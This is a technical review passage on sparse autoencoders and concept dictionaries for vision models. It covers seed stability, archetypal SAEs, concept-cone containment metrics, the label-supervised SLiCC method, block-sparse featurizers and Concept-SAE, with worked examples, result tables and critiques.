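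An average of 0.54 could mean that about half of the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new, or that every atom moved by a similar amount. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at latents one at a time in 96 SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Many latents came back in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

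The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. Their atoms spanned much the same lower-dimensional region in every run, although the individual directions differed. The runs therefore seem to differ mainly in how they divide up that region. It is less clear whether this holds for vision models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched latents by both their cosine similarity and the effect of removing them. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed its test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

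### A remedy that uses no labels

Fel, Lubana and colleagues blame part of the instability on the freedom of the atoms, which can point in directions where the model has no activations. An *archetypal SAE* removes this freedom by making every atom a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patch activations would be too expensive, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the cluster centres instead. Their relaxed version builds the dictionary as

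D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the fixed centres, each row of W holds the weights for one atom, and Λ adds a correction to each atom of length at most δ. Training adjusts W and Λ. The encoder and the sparsity rule can be those of any other SAE.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and still explained 89.3% of the variance. In a test with known answers, the researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether each kind of object had a latent that detected it. An ordinary TopK SAE reached an average accuracy of 81%, and the archetypal versions reached about 94 to 95%.

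The stability result has not held up well. The cluster centres were the same in every run, and each atom started at one of them, so any two dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the effect of this shared start from the effect of the averaging constraint. They used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and measured distance, which is one minus the average cosine of the matched atoms:

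| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts on a small language model, two runs still grew more alike during training, but at about half the rate of ordinary TopK SAEs. Their vision test covers only one class of images, and they did not vary the settings, but it still undermines the claim that the constraint causes the stability. Starting every run from the same place makes the results agree, much as reusing a seed would, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data support those atoms. The rebuttal does not address the collage results.

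Other label-free remedies change the encoder. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties each encoder row to its atom, because training runs can diverge in more ways when the encoder and decoder are independent. In four vision and language settings, the method of Choi and colleagues made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs.

In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed across seeds also tended to be closer to the true one (a correlation of 0.90), so consistency is useful evidence of accuracy. But it cannot replace an outside reference, because different runs can make the same mistake. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours absorption, it does so for every seed, and perfectly consistent SAEs would all have a "beard" latent that misses goatees.

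### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues use labelled concepts as the outside reference and test whether an SAE's dictionary can reproduce the directions that a concept bottleneck model (CBM) learned. They begin by observing that both methods have a list of directions and give each one a non-negative strength, using a ReLU in the SAE and a sigmoid in the CBM. A negative strength would have no meaning, since a concept such as a beard can at most be absent.

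The vectors that a dictionary can build under this rule form its *concept cone*:

C_D = {α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_m d_m, with every α ≥ 0}

The cone of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (1, 1), which is one unit of each atom, but not (1, −1), which would need −1 units of the second atom.

The *containment hypothesis* is that the cone of a good SAE contains the CBM's directions, or comes close to them, and that a few atoms are enough to represent each direction. It doesn't require the CBM to contain the SAE's concepts, so an SAE that also finds studio lighting and car crashes can still satisfy it.

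Containment reveals little about a large dictionary unless the number of atoms per concept is small, because the cone of a large dictionary can contain every direction. Adding a third atom, (−1, −1), to the two above makes the cone fill the whole plane. It now contains (1, −1), which is two units of (1, 0) plus one of (−1, −1), and every other direction, meaningful or not. In 768 dimensions, 769 well-placed atoms are enough to fill the space. If the atoms are random, a dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions has an even chance of filling the space, and one with four times as many is almost certain to, by a theorem that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962.

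Treating a CBM's directions as atoms is also a problem, because a CBM uses them only to read activations, and the right direction for reading a concept can differ from the right one for writing it. In the earlier toy example with beards and hats, (1, −0.75, 0) read beards correctly, but no atom had a negative second entry, so no non-negative combination of the atoms has one either. A perfect beard detector can therefore lie outside the cone of a perfect dictionary, so low containment doesn't always mean the SAE is flawed.

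### What each metric measures

To test containment, Rocchi and colleagues take each CBM direction v and look for non-negative weights α that minimise

‖v − (α₁d₁ + … + α_m d_m)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + α_m)

This is the same trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity as in SAE training, but the vector being reconstructed is a labelled direction instead of an activation.

*Coverage* is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by the total squared length of the originals. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no penalty, (1, 1) has a coverage of 1. The closest point in the cone to (1, −1) is (1, 0), so a direction well outside the cone can still have a coverage of 0.5. The beard detector above would have a coverage of 0.64. High coverage can also be uninformative, because a cone that fills the space contains every direction.

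The *sparsity* of the recovery is the number of atoms with a weight above zero. If "striped belly" needs 300 atoms, the SAE has hardly discovered it, even if the sum is exact. A low count can also mislead, because an atom that merges two concepts still counts as one, and using no atoms gives the lowest count. The count is therefore meaningful only alongside the error. The paper's results tables list the number of active latents per image but not the number of atoms per labelled concept.

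*Geometric alignment* is the average, over all atoms, of each atom's highest absolute correlation with any single CBM direction. Rocchi and colleagues show that coverage can be perfect without exact alignment. Two atoms at small angles on either side of (1, 0) can combine to produce it exactly, though neither points along it. The average also falls when an SAE finds many concepts that nobody labelled, which is consistent with the containment hypothesis. Because of the absolute value, an atom pointing directly away from "beard" counts as a perfect match, even though it cannot help build "beard" in a cone.

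*Activation alignment* makes the same comparison using activation strengths over a set of images, to check whether a latent and a CBM concept respond to the same images. It detects atoms that have the right direction but a badly set encoder or threshold. However, concepts that occur together look alike under this measure, as beards and neckties did in the example with 1,000 faces.

*Regression predictability* fits a linear map from all the latents to all the CBM scores and reports the share of variance it explains, R². A high value shows that the latents jointly contain the information, but it may be spread across all of them. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Take m independent yes-or-no concepts and let each latent equal the sum of all of them plus ε times its own. A linear map can undo the mixing exactly, so R² is 1. Yet the highest correlation between a latent and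 a concept is

(1 + ε)/√((1 + ε)² + m − 1)

which is only 0.11 for 100 concepts and ε = 0.1. Nobody could read such a latent as a concept.

They also compute an F1 score for individual images. They name each latent after the CBM concept it correlates with most, then use F1 to measure how well the names of an image's 20 strongest latents match its 20 strongest CBM concepts.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

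The experiments use whole-image activations from three vision models: ResNet-50, a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and DINOv2. On CUB, the CBM learned the 168 of 312 bird attributes that occur in enough species. On ImageNet, it learned 3,545 concepts. There were six types of SAE: the basic version with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, archetypal, and one based on matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time. Rocchi and colleagues used twice as many latents as dimensions and allowed about 0.5% of the latents to be active, except when they were varying these settings.

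As a check on the metrics, they compared a trained TopK SAE with an untrained one whose weights were random. These are the results for DINOv2, with the two kinds of alignment averaged:

| Dataset and SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CUB, random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
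| ImageNet, random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The random dictionary has much better coverage than the trained one but does worse on every other measure. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the width of the cones. They argue that training pulls the atoms towards the activations, so they spread less widely than random ones. As a check, they measured how well each dictionary covered the other's atoms. On CUB with DINOv2, the random dictionary had a coverage of 0.63 for the trained atoms, while the trained dictionary had a coverage of 0.11 for the random ones.

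I think these numbers count against coverage as a test and against the plain form of the containment hypothesis. A trained SAE whose cone captures 1% of the labelled directions does not contain them. On CUB, even the other metrics separate the two dictionaries only narrowly. One likely reason is that Rocchi and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, by majority vote over its images. Anything that preserves information about species therefore predicts the concepts, and random latents preserve much of that information.

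The comparison of SAE types has the same difficulty. On CUB with DINOv2, the paper singles out the basic SAE and JumpReLU for their coverage of 0.75, far above TopK's 0.14, but the random dictionary also achieved about 0.75. Their higher R², about 0.94 against 0.86 for TopK, is better evidence in their favour. The archetypal SAE had the best F1 of the six types on ResNet-50, but on the other two models the matching-pursuit SAE came close to it, equalled it or beat it. The differences were small on all three models.

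### Where alignment peaks

No sparsity level is best on every metric. Rocchi and colleagues varied the share of active latents from 0.12% to 10% in TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, geometric alignment was highest (0.18) at 0.12% and fell to about 0.07 as more latents became active, while coverage rose from under 0.01 to 0.92. R² peaked at 1.2% and activation alignment at 5%. The paper recommends an intermediate range, given in the text as 0.01–0.05%. But its tables list the values as fractions, so the correct range is about 1 to 5% of the latents, or roughly 30 to 150 active at once in an SAE with 3,072 latents.

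They also varied the expansion factor, the ratio of latents to dimensions, from 1 to 8, and settled on 2. This is a compromise between metrics that move in opposite directions. For DINOv2 on ImageNet:

| Expansion | Coverage | R² | Geometric alignment | Activation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
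| 8 | 0.702 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

According to the paper, coverage levels off beyond a factor of 2, but here most of the increase comes between 4 and 8. Larger cones cover more regardless of what they contain, so that increase may not mean much either. Some R² values at large sizes are also suspect. On CUB, DINOv2 reaches an R² of exactly 1.00 with 6,144 latents, but the usual training set has only 5,994 images. A linear map with more inputs than images can fit almost any scores, so this may be overfitting.

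The best size probably also depends on the type of SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which matches latents directly to annotations, found that TopK SAEs did best with 256 to 512 latents on DINOv2 in one test, while Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to the largest size.

Depth has a clearer effect. When Rocchi and colleagues attached SAEs to the four stages of ResNet-50, coverage on CUB was about 0.05 or lower for the first three stages and 0.61 for the last, which also had the highest R² and F1. Geometric alignment was highest in the first stage, where the atoms mostly represent edges, colours and textures. The labelled concepts are harder to predict from that stage than from the last, as measured by R² and F1, so its high alignment with them is hard to trust.

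### Whether labelled concepts are a fair reference

One objection is that the CBM may be wrong. Its concepts are those that somebody chose to label, and the directions it learned for them may be poor. The choice of labels is especially far from human judgement on ImageNet, where a vision-language model produced the annotations. The main experiments use jointly trained CBMs, and the paper notes that joint training can make concepts less faithful to their names because the class error also influences them.

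Rocchi and colleagues reply that the CBM is only a partial reference, and they do not claim that its concepts are the true ones or that an SAE should match all of them. They argue that if an SAE recovers none of the concepts people expect to find, its whole decomposition is suspect, and that recovering some of them with a few atoms makes it more plausible. They also show that the reference carries some information, since replacing the trained CBM with a random one on ResNet-50 cut coverage from 0.25 to 0.10 and F1 from 0.09 to 0.01. The ranking of the SAE types stayed largely the same whether the CBM was trained jointly, sequentially or with separate concept and class predictors.

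This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the labels are incomplete. It is weaker against the objection that the CBM's directions are badly learned, because an SAE can score higher on the metrics by copying the CBM's mistakes. Suppose the CBM's direction for "beard" is b + 0.25n, like the CAV in the earlier example. A dictionary with the clean atoms b and n covers this direction fully, so the coverage score does not reveal the mistake. The clean beard atom has a cosine of 0.97 with the CBM's direction, while an atom with the same contamination has a cosine of 1, so the contaminated atom would score higher on geometric alignment.

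Stable rankings across CBMs may still reflect spurious correlations, since all three ways of training use the same images and can learn the same correlations. Testing on images that break these correlations would be a better check. The comparison also happens after the dictionary is learned, so it cannot change the dictionary. Some methods therefore use labels in the decomposition itself, for example by learning a separate cone for each label.

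## Letting labels decide which atoms may be used

Researchers can also use labels while training the dictionary. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) give every label its own group of atoms, which can contribute only to images with that label. They introduced the method as SLiCS in August 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026.

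Their labels are mostly broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle". A group holds several atoms so that a dog and a horse can get different combinations of them. Let aᵢ be the activation of image i, B_j the matrix whose columns are the atoms of label j, and z_ij the strengths of those atoms in image i. SLiCC minimises

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Σ_j B_j z_ij‖²

where every strength is at least zero, and z_ij is zero whenever image i lacks label j. The objective needs no sparsity penalty, because the labels already switch off the other groups. The vector B_j z_ij is the image's *component* for label j. It lies in that label's concept cone, the set of non-negative combinations that Rocchi and colleagues study for whole dictionaries.

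SLiCC has to reconstruct what an animal adds to the activation, so its animal component can preserve the difference between a dog and a horse. A linear probe or a concept bottleneck model only has to predict whether the image contains an animal.

This works only if the contributions of separate things in a picture roughly add up. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested this on CLIP by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas. For ImageNet photographs, the best approximation to the joint activation was about 0.48 times one separate activation plus 0.45 times the other. This sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the joint activation and missed roughly 40% of its squared length, so addition is only a fair first approximation for CLIP.

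### Older dictionaries with labels

SLiCC builds on K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006), which generalises k-means clustering. Where k-means represents each vector by its nearest cluster centre, K-SVD uses a weighted sum of a few atoms. Training alternates between finding the weights and improving the atoms one by one.

Researchers used labels in dictionary learning long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to vision models. Gangeh, Farahat and colleagues (2015), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation*, sort the early methods into six families. The simplest learns one dictionary per class and assigns a new image to the class whose atoms reconstruct it best. Label consistent K-SVD is closer to SLiCC. It learns a single dictionary, with a penalty that pushes each image's code towards using only the atoms assigned to its class. *Cross-label Suppression* (2017)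 also labels the atoms but still allows atoms with different labels to contribute to the same reconstruction.

These methods were designed for classification, and their training images generally belonged to one class each. SLiCC applies the rule without exception and extends it to images with several labels, where the components must share one activation.

### Training step by step

The training has a starting step and two steps that repeat:

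1. For each label, collect the activations of all images that carry it and compute their leading singular vectors, the directions that reconstruct these activations best. They become the label's first atoms.
2. With the atoms fixed, find the non-negative strengths that best reconstruct each image from the groups of its labels. This is a non-negative least squares problem, and standard solvers find the exact answer.
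3. Improve one atom at a time. From every image that uses the atom, subtract the contributions of all other atoms. The leading singular vector of what remains becomes the new atom, and its strengths change with it.

Li and colleagues run ten rounds of steps 2 and 3.

Singular vectors come without a fixed sign, so step 3 could return an atom b or its opposite −b. With signed strengths the choice would make no difference, but here it does. Let e be what remains of one image, and let β = e·b. Using b with strength s leaves the error

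‖e‖² − 2sβ + s²

If β is positive, the best strength is s = β, which lowers the error by β². If β is negative, the best allowed strength is zero, which leaves the error unchanged. Using b therefore lowers the total error by the sum of β² over the images with positive β, and using −b lowers it by the sum of β² over the images with negative β. The better sign is the one with the larger sum.

Li and colleagues call this the majority rule, though it compares sums of squared strengths, not numbers of images. With β values of 3, −1, −1 and −1, the atom keeps its sign because the positive value's square is 9 and the negative values' squares add up to only 3, even though three of the four images have negative values. *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, an earlier paper by K-SVD's inventors, recommends handling the same ambiguity by trying both signs and comparing the results.

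The rule finds the best sign for a given direction, but the direction may not be the best one. Suppose three images leave the remainders (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1.2). The leading singular vector is (1, 0), because it captures two of them. If strengths can't be negative, it captures only one and reduces the squared error by 1, whereas (0, 1) would reduce it by 1.44. Finding the best direction under this constraint is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Training would be guaranteed to converge if it skipped every atom update that increased the error. Li and colleagues omit this check in practice, because a temporary increase may lead to a better dictionary.

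### Two labels and one image with both

A small example shows how the labels separate two concepts. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors representing "animal" and "vehicle". Suppose there are only three training images, which show an animal, a vehicle, and both, with activations u, v, and u + v respectively. Each label gets one atom.

The starting step fits the animal atom to u and u + v, since both images are labeled "animal". This gives 0.85u + 0.53v, so the animal atom has a large vehicle component. By symmetry, the vehicle atom is 0.53u + 0.85v, and the cosine between the two atoms is 0.89.

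Step 2 reconstructs the third image exactly, with a strength of 0.73 for each atom. But the image of the animal alone may use only the animal atom, so the vehicle part of that atom causes an error. In step 3, subtracting the vehicle atom's contribution leaves 0.62u + 0.38v of the third image and leaves the first image, u, unchanged. The direction that best fits both is 0.98u + 0.18v. Another round reduces the vehicle part to about 0.08, and further rounds bring the two atoms ever closer to u and v.

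The labels separate the two concepts here because some images have only one label. If the animal never appeared alone, training would have only v and u + v. Atoms along u and v would still give zero error, but so would a vehicle atom along v and an animal atom along u + v. SLiCC's objective does not favor either dictionary. The second has the same flaw as the goatee latent that absorbed the beard, and the labels do not prevent it because every animal image is also a vehicle image.

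### An encoder, and versions with fewer labels

Updating atoms one at a time becomes slow when there are many of them, so Li and colleagues also train SLiCC as an autoencoder. The encoder E is a linear layer followed by a ReLU, and the decoder D is linear. For an image with activation a and labels y, the loss is

1 − cos(a, D(E(a) ⊙ y))

where ⊙ y multiplies each group's strengths by 1 if the image carries the label and by 0 if it does not. The loss compares only directions, because the length of the activation plays no part in the image search that the team uses as its test. After training, the encoder computes all the strengths in one pass and needs no labels.

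When an image contains no animal, the mask zeroes the animal group before the loss is computed, so training does not penalize the group for being active on such images. Strong activity in the animal group is therefore not evidence that the image contains an animal. The image-search tests cannot reveal this problem because they only use concepts that the query image contains.

Two further versions reduce the need for labels. In the first, which is for CLIP, Li and colleagues generate pseudo-labels by comparing each image's activation with the activations of short sentences that name the labels, such as "This is a picture of [label]". They treat the k best-matching labels as present, where k is the average number of labels per image in the dataset. The second is an autoencoder with unnamed groups, which keeps only the k groups with the largest norms for each image. They match these groups to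 concept names separately for every query, so the same group can stand for different concepts in different images. They report only example images for this version.

### Searching for one concept in an image

Li and colleagues test the components with *concept-filtered retrieval*. A user chooses a query image and one concept in it, such as "animal" for a street scene with a dog at the edge. The system computes the image's animal component and ranks the other images by the cosine similarity between this component and their full activations. Unfiltered search uses the query's full activation instead.

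If the query image shows an animal, any result with an animal is a hit under the general label. Under the sub-label, only results with the same kind of animal are hits, although training used only the general labels. For each hit in the top 20 results, precision is the share of hits among the results up to and including that one. A query's average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only hits are in first and third place, it is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The score is the mean of average precision over all queries (mAP@20).

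The team used CLIP with three different image encoders (ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14), and DINOv2. The five datasets were:

- Double MNIST, which has images of handwritten digits and 10 labels.
- Pascal VOC 2012, which has photographs with 4 general labels and 20 sub-labels.
- MIRFlickr25K, which has photographs from Flickr with 11 general labels, 6 of them with sub-labels.
- COCO, whose 80 object categories serve as sub-labels under 12 general ones.
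- A set of collages made from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images with 20 general labels and 100 sub-labels. Each collage places two or three random images in the quadrants of a black canvas.

One of the baselines is SpLiCE, which also splits an activation into named parts but takes its atoms from language. Bhalla and colleagues collected the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions. The atoms are the CLIP activations of these words and phrases. SpLiCE keeps them fixed and finds non-negative weights for each image, trading reconstruction error against the same L1 penalty as in SAE training. Usually 5 to 20 words get a weight above zero. Because CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the space, Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the mean image activation from the images and the mean text activation from the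 text.

SpLiCE can make quite clean edits. On CelebA, setting the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. But the word atoms rebuild the activations poorly, often no better than random atoms. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly not about meaning, but it may still help image search find similar-looking images.

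To filter SpLiCE by concept, Li and colleagues assigned every word to the label with the most similar text activation, then rebuilt the query from one label's words. The other baseline, per-label SVD, is SLiCC's starting step without the later rounds. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Method | COCO, general | COCO, sub-label | CIFAR-100, general | CIFAR-100, sub-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
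| Unfiltered search | 0.794 | 0.694 | 0.601 | 0.450 |
| Filtered SpLiCE | 0.681 | 0.564 | 0.538 | 0.347 |
| Per-label SVD | 0.849 | 0.294 | 0.797 | 0.275 |
| SLiCC dictionary | 0.950 | 0.785 | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| SLiCC autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.810 | 0.950 | 0.758 |
| Autoencoder with signed strengths | 0.936 | 0.664 | 0.893 | 0.620 |
| SLiCC dictionary, pseudo-labels | 0.888 | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.360 |

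Both supervised versions of SLiCC beat unfiltered search on every dataset with every encoder. The gain on sub-labels is the more interesting one, because no training image was labelled "dog" or "horse". However, the team did use sub-labels on validation images to choose the number of atoms per label, between 5 and 20.

The very low sub-label score of per-label SVD on COCO occurred with only one encoder. With the other three, the score was between 0.67 and 0.73, close to unfiltered search. On Pascal VOC, however, it was about 0.3 with all four. A component that identifies animals but does not distinguish between them probably points in nearly the same direction for every animal. On general labels, per-label SVD sometimes scored higher than the SLiCC dictionary, for example on MIRFlickr with DINOv2 (0.967 against 0.943).

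Pseudo-labels from CLIP helped on general labels but not on COCO's sub-labels, and they did worse than unfiltered search on CIFAR-100's sub-labels. They seem to be a poor substitute for annotations when separating finer categories.

Li and colleagues allowed negative strengths by removing the ReLU, which was the only nonlinear part of the encoder. Without it, each component is a fixed linear function of the activation, and the encoder can't switch atoms off. The drop from 0.810 to 0.664 could therefore come from allowing negative strengths, from losing the ability to switch atoms off, or from both.

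A further test combined concepts from two COCO photographs, such as a person from one and a vehicle from the other, and searched for images containing both. Averaged over 12 pairs of concepts on ViT-L/14, adding the full activations gave an mAP@20 of 0.184, and adding the two SLiCC components gave 0.342. The components carry less of the unwanted content, but searches using them still miss most of the right images.

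### What retrieval rewards

The dictionary results in the table use what Li and colleagues call partial disentanglement. To get the animal component, they find the point in the animal cone closest to the query's activation and ignore the other cones. Full disentanglement finds the strengths for all of the query's labels together and then keeps the animal part. This is the decomposition described by the training objective, and it separates the concepts more strictly.

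Suppose the animal group has the atoms (1, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 0) for horses, and the vehicle group has the single atom (0, 0.6, 0.8). The vehicle atom overlaps with the horse atom, perhaps because both often appear on roads. A photograph of a dog beside a car has the activation

(1, 0, 0) + (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0.6, 0.8)

Full disentanglement returns (1, 0, 0), the dog. Partial disentanglement returns (1, 0.6, 0), which includes 0.6 units of horse although there is no horse in the picture. In a search for another photograph of a dog beside a car, the partial component has a cosine of 0.82 with the target, and the full component only 0.71. But the partial component also has a cosine of 0.51 with a photograph of a horse alone, compared with zero for the full component.

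With all four encoders, full disentanglement, the stricter method, scored lower than partial disentanglement on COCO's sub-labels and higher on CIFAR-100's. With ViT-L/14, full disentanglement scored 0.739 on COCO and 0.721 on CIFAR-100, while partial disentanglement scored 0.785 and 0.658. Full disentanglement scored lower on COCO even though it used the query's true labels, which partial disentanglement does not need.

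Li and colleagues suggest that information shared between concepts helps to keep a component similar to its query. This fits both datasets well. In COCO, a bench or a leash gives the search some information about the animal, so leaking some of the scene can help. In the CIFAR-100 collages, the neighbouring pictures are random, so leaking them only adds noise.

The other datasets fit this explanation less well. Partial disentanglement also performed best on Double MNIST with every encoder, although handwritten digits have no shared scene. Full disentanglement performed best on the sub-labels of Pascal VOC with all three CLIP encoders, although these are everyday photographs much like COCO's. Correlated labels can therefore be at most part of the reason. The overlap between cones and the number of atoms in each may also matter.

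Either way, a higher retrieval score is good evidence that the components preserve useful detail about the chosen concept, but it does not establish the stronger claim that the concepts are better separated. Anything that ranks the right images higher can raise the score, including information about other objects that often appear with the chosen one. The test also compares the filtered query with unfiltered candidates, so one side of each comparison is still entangled. A more direct test would check whether the animal component can still predict that there is a vehicle in the picture.

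The words closest to each cone also suggest that the separation is incomplete. Li and colleagues took 10,000 common words and listed the five whose CLIP activations each cone reconstructs best. For COCO's "animal" cone, these are dogs, horses, horse, pups and cows, as expected. For the "accessory" cone, they are rainy, rain, rainfall, umbrellas and rains. COCO counts umbrellas as accessories but has no label for rain. Since every atom in SLiCC belongs to a label, SLiCC must either represent rain with the atoms of a labelled group or leave it out of the reconstruction.

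SLiCC also works on a single activation for the whole image, so its animal component can indicate what kind of animal the image contains but not where it is. Methods that work on patches can locate a concept within the image.

### Concepts with several dimensions

SLiCC gives a concept more than one direction because its labels are broad. There is also evidence that unlabelled concepts need several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) trains *block-sparse featurizers*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a block of b directions as their unit instead of a single direction. A few blocks are active for each patch, and each of these can use all of its directions freely.

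The norm ‖z_g‖ of the list of strengths z_g in block g shows how strongly the concept is present, and the individual strengths show which variety it is. For example, a block for lighting could represent the amount of light through its individual strengths, whereas an ordinary SAE might use a separate latent for each level.

The paper, published in June 2026, compares three designs. The *vanilla* version keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, as the unsupervised SLiCC autoencoder does, but allows negative strengths. The *Grassmannian* version also makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same directions for reading and writing. The *group lasso* version multiplies each block's strengths by

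max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0)

With θ = 1, a block with norm 4 keeps three quarters of its strength, and a block with norm 0.8 switches off.

The team first tested the designs on artificial activations, each a sum of points from a few known shapes such as circles and spheres. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution the block recovered. The three designs reached an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible value of 0.99, while a TopK SAE reached about 0.53. The method therefore works when its assumptions hold. However, the test puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because a single latent has only one direction and cannot rebuild a circle, even if a group could.

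The main result on a real model is for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so Fel and colleagues compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Listing the active blocks takes fewer bits than listing individual latents. For example, naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. But each extra direction in a block needs its own strength, which takes more bits.

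For the Grassmannian design, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block, and it was lower than the one-direction SAE's at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The vanilla design did best with one to three directions, depending on the setting. The differences near the minimum were small, and the researchers trust the sign of the effect more than the exact number.

A second measurement supports the same conclusion. When blocks had room for up to 16 dimensions, the contributions of the average block filled only about three. Blocks vary around this average, and some concepts may well need only one direction.

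InceptionV1 has well-known neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of angles, and SAE latents divide the angles up in a similar way, but a single block covered the whole circle of orientations. To look for lighting in DINOv3, the team rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them. For all twelve, the norm of one block followed the amount of light on the object at every height of the sun.

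Fel and colleagues argue that strengths should be signed, whereas SLiCC's results seem to favour non-negative ones. They differ partly because their groups represent different things. Orientation covers a full circle, and two perpendicular atoms with non-negative strengths can reach only a quarter of it. In a group for animals, the atoms may stand for dogs and horses, and a negative strength for dogs has no obvious meaning. The tests also differ, since one measures how well a block recovers a known shape and the other measures how well a component finds similar photographs. Neither result shows which rule would suit a labelled concept that varies continuously, such as the length of a beard.

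## Supervised latents with masks beside free latents

SLiCC has no atoms for things that nobody labelled, such as rain, and it cannot locate a concept within an image. Concept-SAE, released in September 2025 and since revised, addresses both problems. It gives each named concept a supervised latent that outputs a score for whether the concept is present and a mask showing where it is. A small set of free latents represents whatever the named concepts leave out. The method leaves the vision model unchanged.

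### Labels from other models

Concept-SAE needs no human annotators. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to list attributes that many kinds of image share and software can outline. For CelebA, this produced 37 labels under 11 headings, including beard, moustache, goatee, freckles and Adam's apple. The list for ImageNet is much longer and covers animals, plants, man-made objects and backgrounds.

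A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then estimates whether each concept is present in each image, giving a target score S. A segmentation model called ClipSeg takes the image and the concept's name and returns a target mask M, a map with high values where the concept appears. If the vision-language model finds the concept absent, Concept-SAE sets the whole mask to zero. Without this step, ClipSeg might highlight a clean-shaven chin when given the word "beard", and the chin would become a training example of a beard.

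The developers told GPT-4o that colours and textures were too broad and subjective to segment, but the ImageNet list includes "red object", "bumpy texture" and "slippery surface". Some labels also overlap in meaning, such as "sharp teeth" and "pointed teeth", or "beard" and "goatee".

### Three stages of training

Training starts with the *tokenizer*, the part that reads concepts from an activation a. For each concept it predicts a score s and a mask m, and it minimises

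‖S − s‖² + ‖M − m‖² + 0.1‖W_merge‖₁

The first two terms penalise wrong scores and wrong masks. The third penalises the sum of the absolute values of W_merge, the weights the tokenizer uses to mix the parts of an activation, so each concept tends to depend on only a few parts. Because this L1 penalty applies to weights instead of strengths, it does not limit how many concepts can be active at once.

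The second stage freezes the tokenizer and trains the *aggregator*, a decoder that multiplies each concept's score by its mask and rebuilds the activation from the products. If its output is â_c, the loss is

‖a − â_c‖² + 0.01·KL(softmax(W_merge) ‖ softmax(W_aggrᵀ)) + ‖W_aggr‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the last keeps the aggregator's own weights W_aggr sparse. In the middle term, softmax turns each set of weights into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the KL divergence measures how much two such sets differ. This term pushes the aggregator to write a concept into the same parts of the activation from which the tokenizer reads it. The factor of 0.01 keeps the push mild. An exact match would not always be right, since reading and writing needed different directions in the earlier example with beards and hats.

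In the third stage both concept parts stay fixed, and 36 free latents with a decoder of their own learn to rebuild the residual a − â_c. With z for their strengths and â_f for their output, the loss is

‖a − â_c − â_f‖² + ‖z‖₁

This is the ordinary SAE loss applied to what the named concepts did not capture, but 36 latents are far fewer than an ordinary SAE has. The developers looked at the 16 images that most activated each free latent and found that some latents had a recognisable theme.

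| Stage | Trained | Frozen | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokenizer | Vision model | 30 |
| 2 | Aggregator | Vision model, tokenizer | 50 |
| 3 | Free latents and their decoder | Vision model, tokenizer, aggregator | 30 |

### One bearded face

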